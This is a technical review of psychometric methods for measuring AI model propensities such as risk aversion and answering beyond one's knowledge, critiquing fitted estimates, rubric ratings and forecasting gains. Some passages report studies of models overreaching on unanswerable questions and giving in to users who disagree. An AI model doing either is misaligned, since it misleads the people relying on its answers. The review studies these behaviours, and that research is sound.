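Suppose a test contains equal numbers of items with each of six bands: -3 to 0, -3 to +1, -3 to +2, -2 to +3, -1 to +3 and 0 to +3. A perfectly obedient system at +3 passes every item whose upper limit is +3 and fails the rest. With these results and a = 1, the 2x2PL gives a most likely θ of about 2.2. The estimate has to fall between 2, the highest limit the system exceeded, and 3, the limit it did not exceed. By the same reasoning, an obedient system at +2 would score about 1.5.

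That calculation treats 3 as an ordinary limit. But GPT-4.1 stops searching at 3, so it records 3 both when a system would fail just beyond that level and when it would never fail, however strong the tendency. If the fit instead treated 3 as no limit, the obedient system would pass every item without an upper limit and fail every item with one. A larger θ would always match this pattern better, so the estimate would grow without bound. Most of the published estimates are a little above 2, which suggests that the fit used ordinary limits, although a few answers from each model that broke the pattern would also keep θ finite.

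Neither treatment is satisfactory. Ordinary limits make the formula predict failures from harmless caution, as with the journalist's question, and dropping the limits leaves the most obedient systems without a score. Adding levels beyond 3 would help.

### Defaults without a prompt

A model's score without a system prompt is the study's closest measure of the model's own tendency. For risk, these default scores range from -2.79 for Llama-3.2-3B, which indicates an extreme tendency to gamble, to 1.10 for a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For colour, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 lean towards red, at 1.28 and 1.11, but several others are within a tenth of a level of neutral. All twelve models are within one level of neutral for introversion and ultracrepidarianism.

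A prompt that asks for no preference does not reproduce these defaults. On risk, it moves Llama-3.3-70B from 0.78 to 0.02, as one would hope, but Llama-3.2-3B from -2.79 to 1.33. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary use therefore has to test it without the prompt.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also report a pseudo-R² for their estimates, which measures how much better the fitted θ explains the results than a simple baseline does. A value of 1 means a perfect explanation and 0 means no improvement. For eleven of the twelve default scores for risk, it is 0.12 or less. This is not a problem when θ is close to 0, because nearly every band contains 0, so a neutral system passes almost everything and there is little variation to explain. It is a bigger problem for the models whose scores suggest a bias. The DeepSeek version of Llama-8B has a pseudo-R² of only 0.07. GPT-4o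 and o1, both at -1.34, have values slightly below zero, so their results give little reason to believe that either model is biased toward risk.

The remaining default, Llama-3.2-3B's -2.79, has a better pseudo-R² of 0.46, but a lack of capability may explain the estimate. A system that has no attitude to risk and guesses among the three options would pass a third of each of the same six kinds of item. Its many failures rule out a θ near 0, which would predict success on almost every item. Its most likely θ is about 2.9 levels from neutral in either direction, because a system that far from neutral is expected to fail most items. A slight imbalance in its errors would determine the direction.

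Llama-3.2-3B is the smallest of the twelve models, and comparing gambles takes some arithmetic. Its score could reflect a preference for risk, poor arithmetic or both. Counting how often each model chose the third option, which no level of the tendency favours, would help distinguish these explanations. If the failures come from the tendency, the model should almost never choose that option.

### Failed estimates

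Some estimates are plainly wrong. When prompted to be introverted at level -2, Nemotron-Cascade-14B scores -0.78, as it should, but at level -3 its score jumps to 2.74, which would make it one of the most extraverted systems in the study. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score also jumps, to 3.16 at level -3. On the risk scale, the same model scores 3.64 when prompted to strongly prefer gambling, which is beyond the most cautious level.

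The peaked curve is a likely cause. If a system fails items on both sides of neutral, placing it at either end of the scale fits its results about equally badly, and a search that starts on the wrong side can end there.

At a prompted level of -3 for ultracrepidarianism, o1 scores -13.68, with an error of 393. This estimate of θ is so far outside the scale that moving it further out would not change the formula's prediction for any item, so the results show only that θ is very low. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a pseudo-R² of 1.00 for this estimate and for Nemotron's reversed introversion score, so a perfect pseudo-R² does not guarantee that an estimate is meaningful.

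At least five other estimates have an error of exactly 1.96. A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, so the standard error in these cases is probably exactly 1, a common default in fitting software. The software's search may never have moved from its starting guess. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 both score 1.44 ± 1.96 for introversion at -3, a match that is hard to explain by the two models' behaviour.

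The reported errors can also be too small. GPT-4o and o1 both have a default risk score of -1.34 with an error of 0.02, even though that score explains their results no better than the baseline. The error describes how sharply the likelihood peaks around the chosen θ. Because the 2x2PL is so steep for narrow bands, a few items with narrow bands can create a sharp peak at the wrong θ. Anyone using these scores should check several starting points and plot the likelihood before relying on them.

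### Agreement between prompts and rubrics

The main evidence for the method is that θ follows the prompted level, but the prompts and the rubrics describe almost the same scale. The prompt for +2 on risk allows the model to choose the gamble only if its average payoff is massively higher or the safe option brings a large guaranteed loss. The rubric that Romero and colleagues print has the same two exceptions at +2. A model that follows the prompt will therefore fail the items that a rater using the rubric expects a +2 system to fail.

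The prompt tells the model to prefer certainty even when the gamble is more sensible, so a model that correctly follows its instructions is scored as failing. The correlation between prompted and measured level may therefore reflect how well a model follows instructions, which is a capability, more than any tendency it has.

The experiment still has some value. If θ had not followed the prompts, that would have meant that the items could not tell the levels apart, the ratings were wrong, or the fit could not recover a real tendency. In each case, the method would also be useless for measuring default tendencies. But the same rubric defines both the prompted levels and the ratings. If its description of "strong" risk aversion misses what makes cautious systems fail in practice, the prompts and the ratings will share the error and still agree.

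The prompts also don't fully match the rubric. The printed rubric gives an upper limit of +2 to a choice between $100 for certain and a gamble worth $175 on average, but the prompt for +2 gives an advantage of more than double as a reason to accept a gamble. A model that applies that threshold would take the $100 and fail at a level where it should succeed according to the rubric. Part of the disagreement between prompted and measured levels may come from such mismatches rather than from the models.

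A stronger test would change the tendency without describing it. For example, a developer could train a model on cautious decisions that never mention risk and check whether its θ rises by the expected amount. Another stronger test would use scores from these items to predict what the same models do on tasks not written from the rubric. Default scores suit this second test better than prompted ones because the model gets no instruction about what to do, but many default scores are the poorly supported estimates described above.

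### A battery of 28 propensities

Four scales are too few to profile a system, and one of them, colour preference, is of little practical interest. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released rubrics, items and ratings for 28 propensities, which they drew from research on people and grouped into five clusters.

| Cluster | Number | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | Risk aversion, temporal discounting (a preference for earlier rewards) |
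| Needs | 4 | Intrinsic motivation, needs for affiliation, achievement and power |
| Personality | 5 | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism |
| Influence | 7 | Cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism, narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy, ultracrepidarianism |
| Values | 10 | Universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction |

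Romero and colleagues order the clusters from what they consider closest to an agent's core to what the agent absorbs from society. They accept that this order may not hold for artificial systems. Some scales are also similar. For example, the need for power is a drive to have an impact, while power as a value means treating status and control as desirable. Psychologists separate the two in people, but nobody has shown that language models differ on one without differing on the other.

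GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, using the rubrics and ten settings for each propensity, such as financial advice or network defence. Each item targets the boundary between two neighbouring levels. For instance, an item that separates +2 from +3 on cooperativeness should tempt only a system at +3 to sacrifice its own objective for a partner, so its intended band is -3 to +2. Each item has three options, of which one serves the stated goal, one reflects the bias, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason.

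The items use the six intended bands from the calculations above, in equal numbers for each propensity. Each band has a real limit on only one side, since the other end is always -3 or +3, so no item was written to penalize both extremes. A peak in success would therefore appear only in the average over items with a lower limit and items with an upper limit, as it does on benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless requests. The battery can measure a tendency in either direction, but it is poorly suited to testing whether success on a single item peaks inside a band. The cooperativeness rubric includes an example that could test this. A system must process exactly 50 files, and it can fail by processing only 10 to avoid a partnership or by taking on 90 to help a partner.

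#### How well the ratings match the intended bands

GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, rated every item without seeing the intended band. Two of its ratings were unreadable. Of the other 8,374, 30.5% match the intended band exactly, and 83.2% are within one level at both ends. On average, the rated and intended bands share 80% of the levels that either covers.

The figure of 83.2% is easy to reach. A rater that could tell only whether an item punishes too much of a tendency or too little could answer "-3 to +1" for every item of the first kind and "-1 to +3" for every item of the second. Because the six bands are equally common, it would match a third of them exactly, come within one level on all of them, and have an average overlap of 88%. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three measures. Its task was harder, since it did not know that only six bands were possible, but the overall figures give no evidence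 that it could judge how strong a bias an item tolerates.

Exact agreement is 59.7% for items with an intended band of -2 to +3 and 52.5% for -3 to +2, but only 8.8% for -3 to 0 and 7.7% for 0 to +3. Even a mild bias should make a system fail an item in the last two groups, but GPT-5.1 usually judged that such a system would still choose correctly. Either GPT-5.1 was too lenient or GPT-4o made the right answer too obvious. These items are needed to distinguish a slight bias from none, which matters because most default scores in the earlier study are small.

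Agreement also differs greatly between propensities. Among the propensities with 420 items, cooperativeness does best, with 62.1% of its ratings matching exactly and 97.1% within one level. A rater who used only the direction could match a third exactly. Psychopathy has the lowest share of exact matches, at 6.2%, though 77.6% of its ratings are within one level. Universalism, which values the welfare of all people and of nature, has the lowest share within one level, at 54.4%, followed by benevolence at 64.4%. Romero and colleagues warn against concluding that one cluster works better than another, because the number of items varies from 48 for conformity to 420 for half of the propensities.

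Some disagreement may come from the instructions to GPT-4o. To separate -3 from -2 on risk, the instructions specify a "small to modest" difference in average payoff between the safe option and the gamble. But under the rubric, a system at -2 turns down a gamble only when it is worth well below half of the safe amount. If the difference is small, systems at -2 would also fail the item, and perhaps systems at -1 as well. A rater who applied the rubric correctly would then disagree with the intended band.

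Romero and colleagues wanted each set of items to depend on only one propensity. They had GPT-5.1 rate each item only on the scale for its intended propensity, so their data are not enough to check this. An item in which a system gives up its bonus to help a colleague could depend on altruism and agreeableness as much as on cooperativeness. Rating the same items on several scales would show how often this happens, and running models on them would show whether the scores vary independently.

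No published work has yet tested a model on the battery, and Romero and colleagues do not estimate θ for any system. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands, since the items and the ratings are both based on the same rubrics. Perfect agreement would have shown only that two OpenAI models interpreted the rubrics the same way. Romero and colleagues think the quality of the rubrics will depend on whether researchers can use them to predict and explain what AI systems do.

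## Whether propensities improve forecasts of success

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have tested twice whether propensity ratings improve predictions. Each time, they trained one assessor on an item's capability demands and another on the same demands plus its propensity ratings, and compared their AUROCs. Adding the ratings raised AUROC by almost 0.02 on a set of questions where answering beyond one's knowledge is an obvious way to fail, and by about as much on benchmarks absent from training. It made almost no difference on new items from benchmarks used in training. The cause of the gains is less clear, because the ratings describe the items and do not measure the language model.

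### A test with unanswerable questions

The first experiment uses 360 questions, each with a passage. Half of the passages contain the answer. The model has to answer those questions and say that the rest are unanswerable, so overreach should cause failures on the unanswerable questions and withholding should cause failures on the answerable ones. The questions come from TimeQA and a set that the main text calls MentalQA. The second set is probably MenatQA, because the appendix calls the combined set TimeMenatQA. Both TimeQA and MenatQA consist of questions about time.

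Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran each language model at prompted levels of -2, 0 and +2 for ultracrepidarianism, and trained three assessors for each model at each level. The first used 18 of ADeLe's ratings, the second also used the rating for ultracrepidarianism, and the third used the 18 and the ratings for all four propensities. The researchers split the items into ten groups and forecast each group with a random forest trained on the 324 items in the other nine, so that no forest forecast items it had trained on. The trees did not split sets of fewer than 50 items, which limits how closely they can fit noise in the data.

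The published results cover nine models at three levels, or 27 cases. Averaged over these, the AUROC is 0.667 with capability ratings alone and 0.683 with the ultracrepidarianism rating added. Adding the other three propensities leaves it at 0.683, which makes sense because a preference for red or blue should have no bearing on whether a passage contains an answer.

The table gives the average for each prompted level, calculated from the 27 published rows, with the paper's own averages in brackets.

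| Prompted level | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.670 (0.686) | 0.686 (0.703) | 0.681 (0.689) |
| 0 | 0.663 (0.673) | 0.677 (0.689) | 0.682 (0.693) |
| +2 | 0.668 (0.670) | 0.686 (0.689) | 0.686 (0.689) |

The two sets of averages do not match, and the text mentions ten models, although the results list only nine. A missing tenth model could explain both discrepancies. To produce the printed averages, its AUROC with the three sets of ratings would have to be about 0.83, 0.86 and 0.76 at level -2; 0.77, 0.80 and 0.79 at level 0; and 0.69, 0.72 and 0.72 at level +2. These values are all plausible. The gain from ultracrepidarianism is almost the same with either set of averages.

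The gain is uneven, however. Adding ultracrepidarianism raised the AUROC in 18 of the 27 cases, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged. In five cases, the capability ratings alone did better than both alternatives. Gemma 3 and o1 account for half of the total gain. For GPT-4o, the AUROC rose by 0.029 at level -2 but fell by 0.012 and 0.020 at the other two levels, so it did not improve on average.

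Each model's result is imprecise because there are only 360 items. If a model passes half of them, an AUROC near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.03. The average over models is more precise. Eight of the nine models gained on average, and if the nine were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the mean gain would run from about 0.006 to 0.026. The true uncertainty is larger because all nine models attempted the same items.

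These forecasts are also much weaker than ADeLe's usual ones, which reached an average AUROC of 0.839 on new items from familiar tasks. All 360 questions are of a similar kind, so their capability demands probably vary less than those in ADeLe's battery, and the forests were trained on far fewer examples. Other information can improve forecasts more when capability ratings predict success this poorly.

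### A test on six existing benchmarks

The second experiment uses benchmarks designed without propensities in mind. Three consist of exam questions: a civil service exam, the LSAT for American law schools and the SAT for American colleges. MCTACO and TimeDial test common sense about time, and TruthQuest consists of puzzles about who is telling the truth. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rated every item for introversion, risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism. They left out colour preference because it has no natural counterpart in these benchmarks.

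The study covered twelve models from OpenAI, the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families, and versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In one comparison, the assessors were trained on items from all six benchmarks and forecast success on new items from the same six. In the other, they were trained on five benchmarks and forecast success on the sixth, with each benchmark held out in turn.

| Items to forecast | Average change in AUROC | Models that gained | p-value |
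|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar benchmarks | +0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| A benchmark absent from training | +0.0190 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the ratings made no systematic difference. It comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the twelve changes by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. A p-value of 0.0068 with twelve models means that the ranks of the two losses add up to 6, so both were among the five smallest changes.

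An AUROC increase of 0.019 means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of a success and a failure, the assessor puts 19 more in the right order. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues don't report the starting AUROC. If it were 0.747, ADeLe's average on unfamiliar benchmarks, the number of pairs in the wrong order would fall from 253 to 234, or by about one in thirteen. ADeLe's demand ratings scored 0.055 higher than the trained Llama assessor on unfamiliar benchmarks, about three times the gain from adding propensity ratings. The propensity ratings would rarely change a decision about a single item, but someone who has to choose which of many thousands of answers to check might find them worth the extra work.

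Part of the gain may come from a weakened baseline, because both experiments leave out ADeLe's nineteenth number, unguessability, which is simple to compute. Random guessing succeeds more often on some benchmarks than on others, so unguessability could help the assessor predict success on a benchmark it has not seen. We can't tell whether the propensity ratings would still add 0.019 if the assessor already had this number.

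#### The case for the result on unseen benchmarks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that unseen benchmarks are more relevant in practice, and that the result on them mirrors their first experiment. The first claim is reasonable, because a user with a new kind of work has no record of how the model does on it. The second claim is harder to accept, because the first experiment tested familiar material. Its assessors trained on questions from the same pool of 360 as those they later forecast. The gain on familiar material was 0.016 in the first experiment and 0.0015 in the second.

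A better explanation is that, on familiar benchmarks, a random forest can use the 18 capability ratings to recognise roughly which benchmark an item comes from and then rely on the model's success rate on that benchmark, so propensity ratings add little. This shortcut fails on a new benchmark, where propensity ratings become more useful because they mean the same thing on every benchmark. The first experiment may still have shown a gain on familiar material because half of its questions penalise overreach. This explanation fits all three results but has not been tested directly.

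In their later paper on the battery of 28 propensities, Romero and colleagues describe the findings more narrowly. They attribute the effect to ultracrepidarianism on benchmarks like TimeQA, where half the questions cannot be answered from the passage. They also note that a propensity that predicts success in one domain may be irrelevant in another. This account fits the first experiment well, but it does not explain why ratings of exam questions and logic puzzles would improve forecasts.

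### Ranges against midpoints

To test whether an ideal band needs both limits, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced each band with its midpoint and trained the assessors again. They did this with exact midpoints, with halves rounded to the nearest even number, and with halves rounded away from zero. The table gives the range of results across these three versions. The last column subtracts the loss from the gain.

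| Test | Gain with ranges | Loss with midpoints | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, ultracrepidarianism only | 0.0160 | 0.0121 to 0.0173 | -0.0013 to 0.0039 |
| Unanswerable questions, all four propensities | 0.0160 | 0.0085 to 0.0154 | 0.0006 to 0.0075 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.0190 | 0.0073 to 0.0078 | 0.0112 to 0.0117 |

Ranges did better in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the first experiment, exact midpoints kept only about 15% of the gain. On unseen benchmarks they kept about 60%, so most of the improvement there did not depend on having both limits.

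Ranges distinguish "no demand" from "neutral demand", which share a midpoint of 0. But on the unanswerable questions, one would expect most ranges to touch an end of the scale, because extreme caution is harmless when a question has no answer, as is extreme willingness when it has one. The midpoint is enough to identify such a range. For example, a midpoint of -0.5 can only come from a range of -3 to +2. If nearly all the ranges were like this, they would add no information about ultracrepidarianism, yet they still did better than midpoints by 0.0135.

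One possible reason is that many of the rated bands have both limits inside the scale. Another is that each split in a random forest usually considers only a random selection of the features, often as many as the square root of their total number. If a split considers four features from 18 capability ratings and two limits, it has a 37% chance of including at least one limit, compared with a 21% chance of including the midpoint when that replaces the two limits. The same information therefore has more influence when it fills two columns. Giving the forest the midpoint twice would be a fairer comparison.

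The paper is also unclear about how many columns the ratings filled. It describes each item as a list of 22 numbers, which is 18 capability ratings plus one number for each of the four propensities. Two limits per propensity would make 26.

### Ratings of items and scores of models

The claim in the abstract is stronger: "propensities estimated using one benchmark successfully predict behaviour on held-out tasks". Propensities estimated from a benchmark are values of θ, but neither experiment appears to use θ to forecast anything, since the added features are described in the methods as annotations of items.

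In the first experiment, θ could not have helped because each assessor covers one model at one prompted level. θ would be the same for every item, so a tree could not split on it. For the second experiment, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues state that no feature identifies the model, but a separate θ for each model would partly identify it. They also report no θ for any Llama 3.1 model, although the experiment included that family. Romero and colleagues later wrote that the assessor used "the estimated propensities", which sounds like θ but does not match the original methods.

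The ratings can still carry information about tendencies. A model that overreaches will fail many items whose bands end at 0 or +1, and an assessor trained on its results can learn to predict these failures. ADeLe's assessors learn about capabilities the same way. So if adding the bands improves forecasts, that is some evidence that they help describe when models fail, but not that a score from one test carries over to another.

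A direct test of the abstract's claim would use θ and the 2x2PL to forecast each question. The necessary scores already exist. On the synthetic items for ultracrepidarianism, GPT-4o had a θ of -1.55 when prompted at level -2 and 0.84 when prompted at +2. Suppose an unanswerable question has a band from -3 to +1 and an answerable one has a band from -1 to +3. With a = 1, the 2x2PL gives these chances of success:

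| Question | GPT-4o prompted at -2 | GPT-4o prompted at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, band -3 to +1 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Answerable, band -1 to +3 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

If the method works, the cautious version of GPT-4o should do much better on the unanswerable half than on the answerable half, and the overreaching version should do much better on the answerable half. Comparing these forecasts with the actual results would also test the shape of the curve, which the random forests do not use. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do not report how success on each half changed with the prompted level, so we don't know whether the prompts had the intended effect on these questions.

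### Whether the ratings give away the answer

On the 360 questions, GPT-4.1 first identifies the unbiased option, which amounts to deciding whether the passage contains the answer. A band from -3 to +1 implies that GPT-4.1 classified the question as unanswerable, because overreach can cause failure only on unanswerable questions. A band from -1 to +3 implies that it classified the question as answerable. The rating prompt does not include the correct answer, so GPT-4.1 has to work this out itself, but it may often be right.

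Whether a question is answerable can be enough information for a good forecast. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable, and a model handles 90% of those correctly and 50% of the answerable ones. An assessor given only the type of each question would reach an AUROC of 0.74, above the average of 0.667 from all 18 capability ratings. The actual gain was much smaller. The capability ratings may already capture part of the difference, since one of them concerns the limits of a system's knowledge. Success rates on the two halves may also differ less than in this example.

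The results for the three prompted levels hint that the rating mainly describes the questions. If the rating helped because it matched a model's tendency, it should help most when the prompt pushes the model towards an extreme. At prompted level 0, all nine models had a θ within 0.8 of neutral on the synthetic items, yet the rating still added 0.014, compared with 0.015 at -2 and 0.018 at +2. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that their finding generalises. We would also expect it if the assessor used the rating to identify unanswerable questions, because models at every level may do worse on either the answerable or the unanswerable ones.

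The rounded midpoints give a smaller hint. Bands of -3 to +2 and -2 to +3 have midpoints of -0.5 and 0.5, and they point to opposite types of question. Rounding both midpoints to 0 removes this difference, and that version lost the most accuracy on the 360 questions. The version that lost the least rounded them to -1 and 1, which keeps the difference. The gap between the two versions is 0.005 to 0.007, which could be chance.

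Why the rating helps matters little to a user who only wants a forecast, because the rating is available before the model attempts the question. But the benefit would then come from asking a second language model whether the question has an answer, and a yes-or-no reply might work as well as a seven-level rubric. To test this, one could add a single feature to the capability ratings that records whether each question is answerable. If this gave the same gain of 0.016, the propensity rubric would have contributed nothing beyond that feature.

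### Whether other features would do as well

Answerability cannot explain the gain on the six existing benchmarks, because most of them consist of ordinary questions with a right answer. It is also not obvious how introversion or risk aversion would affect a model's answer to an SAT question. For most of these items, the correct band should be the whole scale, from -3 to +3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do not report how often the ratings differed from this, or which of the three propensities produced the gain.

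Extra features can change a forest's forecasts even when they carry no information. If some of the features a tree considers at a split are useless, the tree has fewer capability ratings to choose from, so the forest relies less on any one of them. This can weaken patterns that hold only in the training benchmarks, which would make forecasts more accurate on an unseen benchmark and make little difference on familiar ones. The second experiment found both results.

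ADeLe's results show that such effects can be large enough to explain the gain from propensity ratings. Cutting the ratings for o1 from nineteen to six raised the AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.027, more than the 0.019 that the propensity ratings added. The 0.019 is less likely to be due to chance, because it is an average over twelve models rather than a result for one. But a systematic effect of the number or type of columns would affect all twelve.

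Shuffling the propensity ratings among the items would test whether the gain comes from propensities. The columns would keep the same values but lose any connection to the questions, so if the gain survived, propensities could not be its cause. A second control would add informative ratings unrelated to propensities, such as how clearly each question is worded. GPT-4.1 has to reason through each item to assign its propensity band, and items that are hard for GPT-4.1 may also be hard for other models. In that case, the bands would partly measure difficulty. ADeLe's published capability ratings came from GPT-4o, so if Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reused them, the propensity columns also added ratings from a newer model.

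### Twelve models and six benchmarks

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the twelve gains are independent, but all twelve models attempted the same items with the same ratings. If the ratings happen to suit one of the six benchmarks, every model is likely to gain on it. Models from the same family also tend to fail the same items. If the gains of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average over twelve models would be no more precise than an average over two independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it would be less precise than an average over six independent ones.

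The low p-value therefore supports the claim that the ratings help with most models like these on these six benchmarks. The more interesting claim is that they help with new benchmarks, but the sample for that is at most six. Three of the six are exams and two concern time, so the benchmark left out of training often closely resembles one of the other five. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues don't report results for each benchmark separately. An equal gain on all six would be more convincing than a large gain on one, but even if all six had improved, the same test applied to six benchmarks could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.031.

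The paper also does not specify whether the AUROC for unseen benchmarks is an average of six separate values or one value computed on all the items together. If it is one value, part of the gain could come from ranking items from an easy benchmark above those from a hard one, rather than from ranking items better within each benchmark.

In an appendix result on familiar benchmarks, one version of the rounded midpoints improved on the capability ratings by only 0.0008, with p = 0.034. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues sensibly dismiss this improvement as negligible, since even a tiny shift can look significant if most of the twelve models share it. Significance is also hard to interpret in the comparison of ranges with midpoints on the 360 questions, because it counts each of nine models three times, once per prompted level, and treats the results as 27 independent subjects.

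The tests also used language models far weaker than current ones. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes about what a passage contains, which would change both the failures that need forecasting and how much a rating for overreach helps to forecast them.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more, relative to capabilities, for agents that work over many steps or interact with others, but they leave testing this to future work. A test would need to show that adding propensities improves on forecasts that use only an agent's ability and the features of a task. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) presents such forecasts for programming tasks.

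Their agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, which is the surrounding software that provides tools and system prompts. Different leaderboards rarely test the same combination of the two, but they often share a language model or a scaffold. Ge and colleagues therefore give each its own ability score and add them:

P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β).

Here θ_m is the ability of the language model, θ_s is the ability of the scaffold and β is the difficulty of the task. If these are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of success is σ(1.0), or 0.73. With a worse scaffold (θ_s = -0.4), the chance falls to σ(0.3), or 0.57. The formula can forecast how a model and scaffold will perform together even if nobody has tested that combination, as long as the data include each of them separately.

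The difficulty of a new task has to be estimated from the task itself. Ge and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of known tasks from agents' results, then fit a linear formula that predicts this difficulty from features of the task. Some features are a language model's embeddings of the task. Others are 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how easy it is to check the result. The inputs include the problem description, the state of the code, the reference solution and the tests that a solution must pass.

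The evaluation used four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contain problems from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains tasks done in a computer terminal, and GSO contains programs that an agent has to speed up. For every new task, the baseline predicted an agent's success using its average success rate on the training tasks. The embeddings, the ratings and the two combined all had a significantly higher AUROC than this baseline on new tasks in all four benchmarks. Combining them was slightly better than using either alone.

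Such forecasts save money, since one run of an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500. They are mainly for benchmark designers, who have a reference solution and tests for every task. Someone giving an agent a new job usually has neither, so forecasts for ordinary use would have to rely on fewer features.

The formula does not account for propensities that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a scaffold can make an agent more cautious by telling it to check every change before moving on. This may help when mistakes are hard to undo and hurt when the agent has to try many things within a limited number of steps. The formula can only represent the scaffold's effect as a shift in ability that is the same for every task, so two agents with the same total ability get the same forecast on each task, even if one is patient and the other hasty.

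Ge and colleagues also fitted the standard formula to all of the results, including those they were trying to forecast. This gives an upper limit on what one number per agent and one per task can achieve. If adding an agent's measured caution and a rated band for each task raised the AUROC above that limit, the improvement could not come from a better estimate of ability or difficulty. This test would be stronger than adding ratings to an assessor, but it requires a θ for each agent, and so far only language models answering single questions have one.

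## Other ways to measure propensities, and how they relate to success

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues infer a propensity from a model's successes and failures on specially rated questions. Most other researchers change a model's personality and look for effects, place it in a staged situation, study records of its work, or ask it to describe itself. These methods cover many more traits and also work for agents, but very few of the studies check whether measuring a propensity improves forecasts that already account for capability.

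### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe human personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods). To measure these traits, people rate how well each statement in a questionnaire describes them, and a language model can fill in the same questionnaire.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested whether language models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, answered questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation. They then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that a bad card would cost points and end the game. They also sorted words like "joy" and "hostile" between two social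 groups, made moral judgements before and after a user disagreed, and answered factual questions, rating their confidence twice.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% had the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These figures are less damning than they look because they come from separate analyses of each model. Each analysis covers 27 runs of one model and controls for system prompt and temperature, so most of the remaining variation in the model's answers is chance. A model that rates itself as slightly more agreeable in one run may not behave more agreeably in that run, even if questionnaires can distinguish agreeable models from disagreeable ones.

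Han and colleagues also pooled all twelve models. The table shows the links that were significant at the 5% level.

| Behaviour | Same direction as in people | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | None | None |
| Stereotyping | Lower with openness | None |
| Giving in to the user | Lower with openness | Lower with neuroticism |
| Overconfidence | Lower with self-regulation | Higher with conscientiousness |
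| Inconsistent confidence | Lower with agreeableness | Lower with neuroticism |

Two more links were significant, but one has a coefficient that rounds to zero and the other has no clear counterpart in people. With 30 links tested, one or two would be significant by chance. The last row is uncertain because the paper's tables conflict on whether a high score means consistent or inconsistent confidence.

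Even where models' self-ratings are linked to their behavior, the link can depend on which models are tested. Among the six large models, those that rated themselves as more agreeable gave in to the user more often, as people do, but the opposite was true among the six small models. An evaluator who pooled the two groups would find almost no link.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues found that giving models an agreeable persona changed how they described themselves far more than how they behaved. They tried to detect the persona from the models' scores. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same increase in how much the models gave in to the user multiplied those odds by only 1.03.

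When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models to show different levels of a propensity, the models' choices did change, but the prompts included a rule for choosing. With a persona described by adjectives, the model has to infer what, for example, an agreeable person would do.

Most of these tasks measure a tendency but not success, although the card game could measure both. Suppose 31 cards earn 10 points each and the other loses 250. A player who plans to turn over n cards gains (65n − 5n²)/32 points on average. The average is highest at 6 or 7 cards, falls to zero at 13, and reaches −95 for a player who tries to turn over all 32. Han and colleagues recorded how many cards each model turned over but not its points, so their results show how much risk each model took but not whether it took the right amount.

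### Steering a model's personality

Researchers can also change the activity inside a model while it answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They found neurons whose activity differs between text that shows a trait strongly and text that shows it weakly, then boosted some of these neurons and suppressed others without changing the model's weights. They steered eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters toward both extremes of each Big Five trait, and gave the steered and unsteered models the same questions from six benchmarks.

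The table compares accuracy at the two extremes. The last column shows the share of model and benchmark combinations where the difference had the same direction as the average difference.

| Trait | High minus low, percentage points | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.17 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 88.1% |
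| Neuroticism | -1.86 | 57.1% |

Chen and colleagues report that 14 of 19 comparisons went in the direction that research on people predicts. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 14 or more would match about 3% of the time, but the comparisons share models and questions, so the evidence is weaker than that. The breakdown by trait also doesn't fit the total. They report a match rate of 87.5% for both openness and conscientiousness, which requires at least eight comparisons each, and 57.1% for neuroticism, which requires at least seven, so these three traits alone would need at least 23 comparisons.

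#### Changed propensity or damaged capability

Steering might lower accuracy by changing a propensity or by disrupting the network. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, steering toward either extreme of any of the five traits lowered average accuracy in the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering toward low extraversion reduced it the most, by 39.5 percentage points from about 62%.

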